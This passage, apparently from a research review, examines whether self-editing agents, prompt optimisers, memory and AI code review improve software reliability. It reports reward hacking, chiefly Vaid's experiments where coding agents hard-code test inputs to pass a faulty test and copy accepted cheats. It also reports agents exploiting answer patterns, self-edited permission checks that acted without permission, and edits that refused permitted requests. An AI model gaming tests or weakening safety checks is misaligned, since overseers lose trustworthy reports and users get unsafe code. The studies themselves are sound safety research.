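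The edits had large effects, but these mostly cancelled out. In the main run on SWE-bench Verified, a typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The average gain was 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 over 39 edits, so the true average could easily be zero. Yet the best agent in that run scored 50%, up from 20% at the start.

### How selection raises a score

Selection can produce such a rise even if the edits have no effect on average. Suppose each edit is equally likely to add six points or subtract six, and a gate measures the effect without error and accepts only edits that raise the score. After ten edits, the gate has accepted about five, and the score has risen by about 30 points.

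He simulated this process with edits whose true effects averaged zero but varied as much as the real edits' effects appeared to. The simulation followed the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. Over 2,000 simulated runs, the median best score was 0.51, compared with 0.50 in the real run. In a variant where every working agent replaced its parent regardless of score, the best score after 80 rounds of editing was 0.24 in the simulation and 0.23 in the real run.

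The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation took its settings from the same runs it was meant to reproduce, and 90% of the simulated main runs ended between 0.37 and 0.65, a wide range. It shows that selection among undirected edits could have caused the rise, but not that it did. It also doesn't show that the improvement was an illusion, since the edits that survive in the simulation do make the agent better at the test tasks.

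But measurement error can create false gains. Scores in these runs may vary by about 3.3 points from chance alone. If ten useless edits each had an independent error of that size, the best would appear to gain about five points, and that gain would disappear on a retest.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results come from the best of many edits. When a product adds a rule after a failure without testing it, its reliability depends on the average edit instead. If the average edit breaks almost as much as it repairs, accumulating such rules may do little for reliability.

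Letting the agent edit itself did have one measurable advantage in the logs. On SWE-bench, 49% of its attempts produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the original agent edited all its descendants, so there were more working agents to select from.

### When the editor sees the failure

In two further experiments, small models revised their own instructions or code after seeing a failed question and its correct answer. The first used Qwen3-4B, an open model, on 180 reasoning questions. Of 27 edits to three sensible lines of instructions, 14 (52%) fixed the question that prompted them, while the edits fixed an average of 27% of the other failures. However, the average edit lowered the total score by 19 percentage points, because it fixed about 10 of the 37 failures but broke about 44 of the 143 correct answers.

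More than half of the broken answers failed on form, often because the model had rewritten the line that controlled answer length and format. With more lenient scoring, the loss was still 9.8 points.

Edits helped more when the instructions contained planted errors, such as a rule to round every arithmetic result to the nearest ten. They raised the score by 5.4 points on average, and similar failures improved too. But another planted rule required counts to be written in words, so the model answered "five" where the expected answer was "5". In six of 12 such cases, the model wrongly concluded that it had not followed the rule. None of the 12 edits solved the problem, and two stated the bad rule more firmly.

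In the second experiment, the model could not change the answer format, and every edit was scored on questions not used for editing or selection. To test the effect of feedback, the experiment compared edits based on a particular failure with edits based on another failure from the same category. With Qwen3-4B, edits based on the failure itself were 20 percentage points more likely to repair it (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). With Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, the increase was 6.7 points and not statistically significant.

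This better targeting did not by itself improve results on unseen questions. Qwen's edits to clean instructions lowered its score on those questions by 0.2 to 1.0 points, while its edits to instructions with the rounding rule raised the score by 2.2 to 4.4 points. Eight rounds of revision to the instructions with the rounding rule raised the score by 13 to 15 points, and the prompt optimiser GEPA raised it by about the same amount. All three methods achieved their gains by removing the rounding rule, and none improved the clean instructions.

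Edits also improved results on unseen tasks when the agent's mistakes hadn't been planted. One agent, which wrote short programs to query a shop's database, made some systematic mistakes, such as comparing dollars with cents. Editing the right part of its instructions or code raised its score on unseen questions by 9.8 points. However, that part was chosen using knowledge of the correct program, which a real system wouldn't have.

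In this agent, another failure of the same kind was as useful to the editor as the target failure, because both had the same cause. This suggests that rewriting works best when many failures share a cause that the editor can address. That condition wasn't varied independently, so this explanation is plausible but not established. The models are also far smaller than those in commercial coding agents.

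### Prompts improved with wrong answers

If prompt optimisers learn from the content of failures, feeding them wrong answers should damage the result. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations. For the arithmetic, they added a random number to each correct answer before showing it to the model that revised the prompt.

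The experiment showed no significant loss from the wrong answers. It had about a 79% chance of detecting a large loss in any one comparison when each new prompt automatically replaced the last, but only a 12% chance when a validation test chose among several prompts. A moderate loss therefore remains possible. Leaving the answers out altogether did reduce scores on the logic puzzles.

Melcer and colleagues think that the optimiser mostly learns general habits, such as reasoning in steps, using the required format and not giving up early. Qwen's 20-point gain from relevant feedback is compatible with this, because it concerns the repair of one failure, while the wrong-answer experiment measured the final score on other questions.

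One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles raised Claude's score with a false rule. Each puzzle asks who is telling the truth, and occasionally the correct answer is "unknown". The prompt stated that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers", which helped because Claude answered "unknown" too readily. The rule came from a mistaken criticism that Claude wrote, in a separate role as critic, of a puzzle that had no definite answer for one of the people in it. Testing on unseen puzzles of the same kind wouldn't reveal that the rule is false, because it would raise the score on those too.

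In the experiment, choosing the best of five candidate prompts clearly beat accepting every new prompt, but accepting or rejecting a single candidate showed no significant advantage. The acceptance gate seems to have helped here mainly by finding good prompts among several candidates, and less by blocking bad ones.

### Instruction files on real code

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help coding agents complete tasks. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and on 138 tasks from 12 smaller repositories whose developers had added such files. They also had a model write a file for each repository, using the agent's recommended command.

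Compared with having no file, model-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models' ($p = 0.038$). Model-written files also raised the cost per task by 20% to 23%, and stronger models did not consistently write better files.

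The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a Python package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the cost. But overviews of the repository, which most of the model-written files contained, didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result from 288 runs with newer models. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With only 17 tasks, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time, so it can't rule out a useful gain. The attempts that nearly succeeded are more informative. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired but wrote code that retried after the failure, a choice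 that no fact about the repository would have corrected.

An instruction file can still save time. One included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude then ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt, down from 3.7. Its attempts took about a quarter less time, although this result comes from just five tasks.

Both experiments counted a task as solved if the tests passed, so an instruction to follow the project's naming conventions could help a maintainer without raising these scores. The instruction files were also fixed in advance, and a rule written in response to a repeated failure may help more than an overview. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting files to requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere in the repository.

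### The best results on unseen tasks

Prompt optimisers have produced large gains on test questions that they hadn't used to edit or select prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports results for one optimiser on six tasks, including mathematics, instruction following and questions that require several documents. The optimiser raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0% to 65.2%, and that of the open model Qwen3 8B from 45.2% to 54.9%. On the multi-document questions, GPT-4.1 Mini improved from 38% to 69%. The prompts developed for Qwen also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points when used unchanged, so their benefit wasn't limited to the model they were developed for.

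The gains were uneven, and combining prompts sometimes lowered scores. A variant of GEPA that merged parts of successful prompts reduced Qwen's score for instruction following from 36.9% to 28.2%. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) later reported that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 250 unseen mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The winning prompt included an instruction to give only the final answer in a box, so some of the gain may have come from cleaner output. In another condition, the gain shrank to 0.4 points on the test problems.

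Letting a coding agent edit the whole system, including its tools and code, produced larger gains. In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol improve an agent that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. The table shows the improved agent's accuracy on unseen tasks from the same five benchmarks.

| Task | Before | After | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 27.7% | 69.4% | Retry when the generated code fails |
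| Questions about Treasury documents | 32.2% | 53.9% | Tidy the answer and call the model more often |
| Simulated household tasks | 57.8% | 99.8% | Replace the model with a fixed program |
| Questions from search results | 76.4% | 82.4% | Rearrange the search results and tidy the answer |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 26.1% | 64.9% | Answer some questions from patterns in the options |

The spreadsheet result is the best evidence here that an agent can improve another agent's coding work. The household and mathematics results are a different kind of success. In the household tasks, the optimiser found that the simulated world was regular enough for ordinary code to handle. In the mathematics tasks, it found that the wording of the options often gave away the answer. Unseen questions from the same benchmark contain the same patterns, so a higher score on them could reflect better guessing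 rather than better mathematics.

A harder test is to improve the agent on one benchmark and measure it on another. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a coding agent's harness, using a DeepSeek model. They compared their method with three earlier ones, Meta-Harness, Self-Harness and RRSI, on 113 tasks from a benchmark that shared no repositories with the tasks used to edit the harness. The original harness solved 73.2% of the 113 tasks.

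| Method | Failures repaired, as a share of all runs | Successes broken, as a share of all runs | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7% | 16.8% | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 13.3% | 13.0% | +0.3 |
| RRSI | 11.5% | 11.2% | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 13.0% | 9.7% | +3.2 |

Meta-Harness had gained two points on the tasks it was edited on, so a gate that used only those tasks would have approved a harness that made the agent worse on other tasks. All four methods repaired a similar share of failures and differed mostly in how much they broke. Some of the repairs and breakages are probably due to chance, since an unchanged agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The 3.2-point gain is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to +8.8.

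TransHarness prompts the agent to check the task's requirements again in particular situations, such as when it is about to submit its work. When Xia and colleagues gave the same advice at the first opportunity, the success rate fell from 76.4% to 72.6%. When they replaced the advice with a fixed correction, the rate fell to 65.5%. A correction taken from one task evidently did harm on others. The rule "Status fields must be enums" would do the same in the shop.

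Harnesses built from 25 or 50 tasks did worse than the original on the new benchmark, and only those built from 75 or 100 did better. A company that writes rules from a handful of incidents may therefore need many more before the rules help with other work. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy under the same conditions, and reporting regressions and costs along with gains.

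### An instruction that passed weeks of tests

Careful review can still let a harmful instruction through. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. Anthropic's staff, not an agent, made all three, but a model's edits would have to pass similar checks.

The team made the first change on 4 March, lowering the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays even though it knew its tests showed slightly worse results. Users preferred the better answers, and the team reversed the change on 7 April.

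The change most relevant to instruction revision was a line added to the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so the team told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The team found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and released the line on 16 April. After the complaints, the team removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the team withdrew the line on 20 April.

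A drop of that size is hard to detect. If an agent normally solves 70% of its tasks, a test that compares separate samples would need nearly 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67%. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a gate with a few hundred tasks will still often miss the drop. The choice of tasks also matters, because a word limit may hurt performance only on long tasks.

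The third change contained a bug in ordinary code. To save money, the program was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasons for its earlier choices. Several human and automated reviews missed the bug, as did unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic released the change on 26 March, took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

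Anthropic later reran Code Review on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the other repositories it needed, and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a stronger model with more context can catch what an earlier review missed, but the test covered only one bug and does not show how many false alarms the same setup would raise on correct changes.

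When the company changes the system prompt, it now runs a broad set of tests on each model and continues to measure the effect of individual lines. Any change that might make Claude less capable also gets a waiting period and a gradual release, so that problems can show up in use before the change reaches everyone.

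## How errors become lasting

A mistake in one function usually stays in that function, but if later agents read it, run it or learn from it, they can repeat it many times. For example, the word limit Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt could affect any task during the four days it was there.

As a made-up example, suppose a wrong rule applies to three of the online shop's changes each week and agents follow it 80% of the time. Over 40 weeks, it would spoil 96 changes (3 × 0.8 × 40). If someone removed it after one week, it would spoil two or three.

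### Wrong rules in memory

Agents depend most on stored rules when the code doesn't show which choice is right. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a repository with two login modules that export the same function. The team had approved only one, but nothing in the code showed which. New sessions always chose the wrong module until one session recorded the decision for later ones, and never did afterward. This held for both a leading model and a small one. The result is a good reason to store decisions, but agents would probably follow a wrong note just as readily, because they have nothing to check it against.

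Deleting a wrong rule may not remove the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle it calls error reproduction. An agent follows a stored rule, and the harness records what the agent did. Later, a model extracts lessons from the record and writes the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. For example, if the shop's agents have computed payment keys from order numbers in ten places, a model that summarises the shop's conventions will find ten examples of the practice.

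A simple calculation shows why this matters. If each copy of a wrong rule leads on average to $R$ new copies, and $R$ is below 1, the expected total is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

Suppose each copy of an error produces $R$ new copies on average. If $R$ is below 1, one error leads to an average of $1/(1-R)$ copies in total, including the original. That is two copies when $R$ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If $R$ is above 1, the error can spread indefinitely. Wang and colleagues didn't estimate $R$. They found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with error reproduction but don't prove it.

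They also compared agents that keep no rules with agents that do, using three open models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Agents that stored only raw records of past attempts succeeded 53.5% of the time on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored only rules drawn from those records and 49.3% for agents that stored both. The best design succeeded 59.9% of the time. It kept the records, wrote guidance for each task when that seemed useful, and then discarded the guidance. In a direct comparison, discarding the guidance beat storing it in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. These tasks are very different from work on a codebase, where many rules record decisions that an agent couldn't work out again.

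The evidence on memory in coding agents isn't encouraging either. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a benchmark of memory systems on real repositories in which 11 of 12 pairings did no better than working without memory. In *REM* (2026), memory helped mid-range models but made the strongest ones worse, although most comparisons used a single run. A team that stores every lesson therefore risks lasting errors and may see no benefit.

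### Code and shortcuts that agents copy

Agents read existing code before they add to it, so poor code can act as an unwritten instruction. If the shop's payment function hides errors from the provider, an agent writing the refund function may conclude that this is how the shop handles errors and do the same. Such copying is hard to forbid because human reviewers often ask for new code to match the rest of the project.

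The closest experimental evidence is about cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task, and forbade code that recognises particular test inputs. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to make the faulty test pass.

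Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a file containing its teammates' code from the previous round. The harness labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The acceptance rule itself was part of the cause. When Vaid told agents working alone that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 44% cheated.

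Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it less often when it was labelled "rejected", but most still did. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. The rejected code still showed later agents how to pass a test that no honest program could pass.

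In the experiment most like a shared codebase, which used no labels, Vaid placed 256 agents in a network, made one of them cheat in every round, and let each agent see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

However, cheating mostly stopped carrying over to new problems once agents could no longer see the earlier cheat. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Starting each task in a new session therefore seems to prevent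 most of the carry-over, but it can't help if the next agent can read the bad code in the repository.

Models also differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result doesn't establish that one company's models are generally safer, because Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments also used problems that only a cheat could pass. OpenAI's audits found many tests that reject correct code, so such problems do occur in practice, but they are presumably a minority.

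### Gates that rely on old evidence

Like the shop's shortened enum rule, a bad lesson can pass a gate that only replays the task it came from. *Hippo* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answered questions about projects on GitLab, a code-hosting site. One task asked which of the user's repositories had more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lessons had access to this answer, and it wrote one that said to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved the lesson and answered "N/A" even though suitable repositories existed. It failed all eight attempts at each task.

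The developers then withheld the correct answers from the model that wrote the lessons and stopped it from learning from lucky successes. The new lesson was to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded. Because the developers made both changes together, their separate effects are unknown. The bad lesson would have passed a replay of the first task, where "N/A" was the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues warn that when the same or related tasks are used to write, select and score an edit, adaptation to the test can look like general progress.

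A gate can also rely on test results that were once right but are now out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with programs that check permission before they act. The original program checked on every request. Models repeatedly edited it to use fewer resources or be easier to maintain. One edited program that passed all the tests used fewer resources by saving the result of the check and checking again only when the version number of the user's access token changed.

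The researchers then changed the environment so that someone could withdraw permission at a higher level without changing the token. The edited version kept acting without permission, while the original program worked correctly. Every edit in 72 runs with three editing models had passed full testing before this change. Afterwards, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse permitted requests instead, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct.

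Further editing quickly repaired the unsafe programs, but the repaired versions didn't always replace them in use. In another 48 runs, Zhang and colleagues used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source system that also keeps an archive of programs with their scores. When they selected programs by the stored scores, the same 22 unsafe programs stayed in use to the end of 100 rounds, although every affected archive contained a correct program. The scores had been recorded before the change and still ranked the cheaper programs higher.

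Even with up-to-date tests, a harness needs a rule for what to run when the current version and every proposed edit fail. Many gates keep the current version when they reject an edit, which makes sense only if the current version works. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each try to repair 42 failing programs, with two proposals per program. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposals failed the tests. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while going back to the original made them all safe.

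### Models trained on code they approved

Errors can also enter a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Revising instructions does not change the weights, so a developer can delete a bad instruction, but an error in the weights is not stored as a line of text that can be removed.

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four small models on their own programs for five rounds. In each round, the current model wrote code, a filter selected 5,000 samples, and the model trained on them. One filter accepted only code that compiled, and another checked length and repetition. In two forms of self-review, the model scored its own programs and kept the best quarter. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems solved. Its last column gives the better form of self-review for each model.

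| Model | Before training | After 5 rounds, no filter | After 5 rounds, compile check | After 5 rounds, self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) | 18.9% | 7.9% | 9.2% | 11.6% |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 31.7% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 45.1% | 4.9% | 10.4% | 14.6% |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 32.8% | 17.7% | 18.9% | 16.5% |

Every model ended far below its starting score, no matter which filter was used. None of the filters tested whether a program solved its task, so wrong programs that compiled went into the training data.

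Song and colleagues explain mathematically how self-review can stop working. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the chance that the model writes program $c$ for task $x$, and $r(x,c)$ the chance that the reviewer accepts it. Among accepted programs, the share of $c$ is

$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\, r(x,c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\, r(x,c')}$$

If the reviewer is equally likely to accept everything the model tends to write, $r$ cancels and $q$ equals $p$. The model then trains on the same mixture of programs as it would without review. By the fifth round, self-review in Qwen2.5-Coder came close to this on one measure. Of the programs it selected, 32.0% passed a basic execution check, compared with 33.4% of unfiltered programs and 89.8% of programs that passed the compile check.

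However, the better filter depended on the benchmark, so the results don't show that self-review is worse than a simple external check. Self-review gave the best final HumanEval score for three of the four models. On MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 69.8% to 8.2% with self-review and to 14.8% with the compile check. Adding 5% of fresh, verified data didn't prevent the decline either.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest has 7 billion parameters. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, trained six models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on their own solutions without checking whether they were correct. All six improved, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench. The number of rounds can't fully explain why these results were much better. Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained for only one round,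 but Song and colleagues' Qwen model had already fallen to 29.3% on HumanEval after its first. The experiments also differed in their training problems and in how they sampled the programs.

Several rounds of training a model on its own output can help if the filter is strict. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, had a 14-billion-parameter model write complete video games and kept only those that launched without errors. Over three rounds, the share of its games that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on types of game it hadn't trained on. With a check that accepted almost everything, the first round brought no gain. Each round also included 111 reference games and restarted from the original model, which probably helped prevent a decline.

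In a separate experiment with programming problems, discarding three-quarters of the correct programs while keeping the number of training examples the same made almost no difference to performance. Letting wrong programs make up a quarter of the examples lowered performance by about 1.6 percentage points. A company that trains on its agents' code should therefore prefer a filter that rejects too many correct programs to one that accepts too many wrong ones. The largest model tested is far smaller than those in commercial coding agents, so the size of the effect in those agents is unknown.

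### Finding and removing stored errors

To remove a wrong rule completely, a team has to find the other rules that came from it. In their analysis, Wang and colleagues attach to each record of an attempt a list of the rules in the agent's context, and they keep the list after deleting the rules. A team could use such lists to find the attempts made with the wrong rule in context, then look for later rules drawn from those records. This would only identify rules that might have come from the wrong one, because an agent can read a rule without acting on it. A link from a rule to its source isn't enough by itself either, because a model can add claims that aren't in the source, as Kleene's did.

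According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, when a developer reverts a change, the system should also remove the memories that came from it, but this is still an open problem. Without this step, the shop could revert a faulty payment fix and keep the rule a model learned from it.

Expiry dates limit the harm from a wrong rule even if nobody notices the error. Copilot Memory's 28-day limit would reduce the number of changes affected by the wrong rule in the first example from 96 to about ten. But expiry also removes good rules, and a model may write the wrong one again from old records. There is little evidence on how quickly a system should forget. Wang and colleagues varied how fast their agents discounted old feedback when choosing how to use past records. With one model on household tasks, slow discounting gave 96.0% success, no discounting 88.7%,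 and two faster rates 87.3% and 90.0%. The uneven pattern suggests that some of the difference is due to chance.

The evidence is strongest for re-testing. In their 72 runs, Zhang and colleagues separately varied how the harness chose which program to edit and which to run. The last column shows failures on tests that combined events in new ways.

| Program to edit chosen using | Program to run chosen using | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Unsafe on new combinations |
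|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old results | Old results | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Current tests | Old results | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Old results | Current tests | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| Current tests | Current tests | 0 | 72 | 0 |

Re-testing only the program to be edited did not change these outcomes, because the unsafe program kept running. Re-testing the program actually running removed every failure on the main tests. A team could record the conditions under which each rule or program passed and re-test it when those conditions change. For example, the shop could re-test its payment rules whenever the provider changes how it handles keys.

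Old tests still miss some faults, so a gate also needs new ones. In the 48 runs with archives, updating all the scores reduced the number of unsafe programs on the main tests from 22 to zero. On new combinations of events, three programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the scores were out of date. Vaid similarly recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, although the experiments didn't test this.

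Warning agents before the system accepts bad code also helps. When Vaid had an honest agent point out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled code, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record helps. Removing them would be a simple change for many teams.

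Restoring an earlier version is the quickest remedy, but that version must also pass the current tests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, some programs that had passed the old tests failed after the permission rules changed. If no saved version passes, the safest choice is to pause the program until one does.

The version that a model starts from also affects the repair. Zhang and colleagues took 42 failed programs and had models either edit the failed version or start again from the original. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when models edited the failed version, compared with one when they started from the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, and stronger models left fewer failures with either method.

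Self-editing still brought benefits with these precautions in place. In a longer experiment, all the runs that used full testing or rolled back to a version that passed the tests ended with correct programs. Running costs were more than 43% lower on average, excluding the cost of the tests. But every run began with a correct program, and the researchers knew exactly what the tests should require. The shop's first payment function already charged some customers twice, so restoring it would bring back that bug.

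## Whether software in production has become more reliable

Companies mostly count reverts and incidents to measure how reliable their software is when they use reviewers, loops and rules together. Experiments on a single reviewer, loop or rule can't show this. An incident is a failure in production, such as an outage, serious enough for somebody to record.

Wang reports that merged PRs in Claude Code's codebase more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no rise in the share of reverts at a company whose developers doubled their PR output. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) found slightly fewer reverts for AI-written than for human-written code at Google. Adams and colleagues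 found far fewer reverts and incidents among changes reviewed by Meta's RADAR than among other changes. But in Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*, which covers 22,000 developers, incidents per merged PR more than tripled as teams used more AI.

| Where | Who measured | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, June to September 2026 | Anthropic | Later changes with earlier ones | Share reverted down more than 40% |
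| One mid-sized company, 2024 to 2026 | Independent researchers | Before and after developers adopted AI | Share of reverts flat |
| Google's C++ code, April 2025 to April 2026 | Google | AI-written with human-written changes | About 0.9 times as many reverts |
| Meta, up to May 2026 | Meta | Automatically reviewed changes with all others | A third of the reverts, a fiftieth of the incidents |
| 4,000 teams, two years to March 2026 | A vendor | Quarters of highest and lowest AI use | Incidents per PR up 242.7% |

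These results can all be true at once. None of the comparisons sets AI review against human review on similar changes.

### Claude Code's falling revert rate

A lower share of reverts can still mean more reverts. If merged PRs exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, then

$$\frac{\text{reverts in September}}{\text{reverts in June}} = 2 \times (1 - 0.4) = 1.2$$

The team would have reverted 20% more changes than before. Both published figures are minimums, so the true number of reverts could have risen or fallen. For example, a 50% drop in the share of changes reverted would cancel out a doubling of pull requests. The share is the better measure of how far to trust a single change, but a user's experience depends on the number of faulty changes that get through.

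Introducing AI review can't explain the fall in the revert rate, because Anthropic was already running Code Review on nearly every pull request in March. Later improvements to the reviewer may have helped. But Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5 around the middle of the period, and a model that writes fewer bugs lowers the revert rate even if the review stays the same.

The share of changes reverted may also have fallen because the mix of changes became easier. Suppose that in June the team merged 1,000 changes and reverted 20 of them, or 2%. In September it merged 1,000 similar changes and again reverted 20, but it also merged 1,000 very simple ones and reverted four. The share reverted fell by 40%, to 24 out of 2,000, or 1.2%, although the team got no better at the original kind of change.

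The three-round limit on reviews could also have contributed, if the team introduced it during these months. It may have reduced breakages. Authors may also have abandoned difficult changes that reached the limit, so those changes never needed a revert.

Staged release keeps other failures out of the count, because a team can protect users by turning off a feature flag, which leaves no revert to record.

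The team may also still revert some of the September changes. When Anthropic published the figures in mid-October, a typical September change had been in use for about a month and a typical June change for about four. If half of all reverts came within a month of the change, and half of the remainder in each month after that, the team would have made 94% of the eventual reverts for June but only 50% of those for September. The revert rate would appear to fall by 47% even if the true rate had stayed the same. If half came within three days instead, and the rest followed at the same pace, the September changes' shorter time in use would make almost no difference. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code constantly, so they probably notice most faults quickly.

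### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked developers to double their merged pull requests (PRs) within a year by using AI. The company gave its records for 802 developers and 196,212 PRs to He and colleagues, but took no part in the analysis. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 PRs a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers attribute an increase of about 46% to each developer's own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest of the increase came from AI.

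The company's number of PRs grew by a factor of 3.1, while its pool of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. The share of PRs with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of PRs at first and 21% later, and they approved about half of all PRs without comment throughout.

Despite this, the share of PRs that were reverts declined slightly. This is good evidence that a company can move much of its reviewing to AI without a sudden drop in quality. The number of reverts still went up, as it may have at Anthropic. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times, while total PRs per developer had grown 1.8 times.

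Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than PRs in general, so they made up a larger share of the work. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no issue-tracker data. In the two weeks after merging an AI-labelled PR, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, but this comparison leaves out fixes by colleagues and bugs that took longer to appear.

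The study also can't isolate the effect of AI review. Developers started using AI to write code at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had started with those who had not. They couldn't do the same for AI review because it reached almost everyone at once.

### Comparing different kinds of change

Tran and colleagues could identify AI-written code at Google because the company's tools record whether a person or a model produced each part of a change. The AI-written C++ changes had a lower revert rate than human-written ones, but they failed to build about 1.3 times as often. Reviewers also left 1.92 times as many comments that the author had to resolve before submitting the change. The lower revert rate therefore applies to code that reviewers had already spent extra effort on, and a company that stopped human review couldn't count on the same result.

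Meta's figures look much better, but RADAR leaves the riskier changes to people, so the two groups of changes differed in risk from the start. The changes RADAR handles would probably cause fewer incidents even if its language model never read them. Adams and colleagues say their result is not a causal estimate.

According to a footnote, experts examined every incident, apparently to decide whether a human reviewer would have caught the fault, and concluded that a reviewer would have caught none of them. The experts made this judgement afterwards, and nobody tested it by giving the changes to a human reviewer.

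### The tripled incident rate

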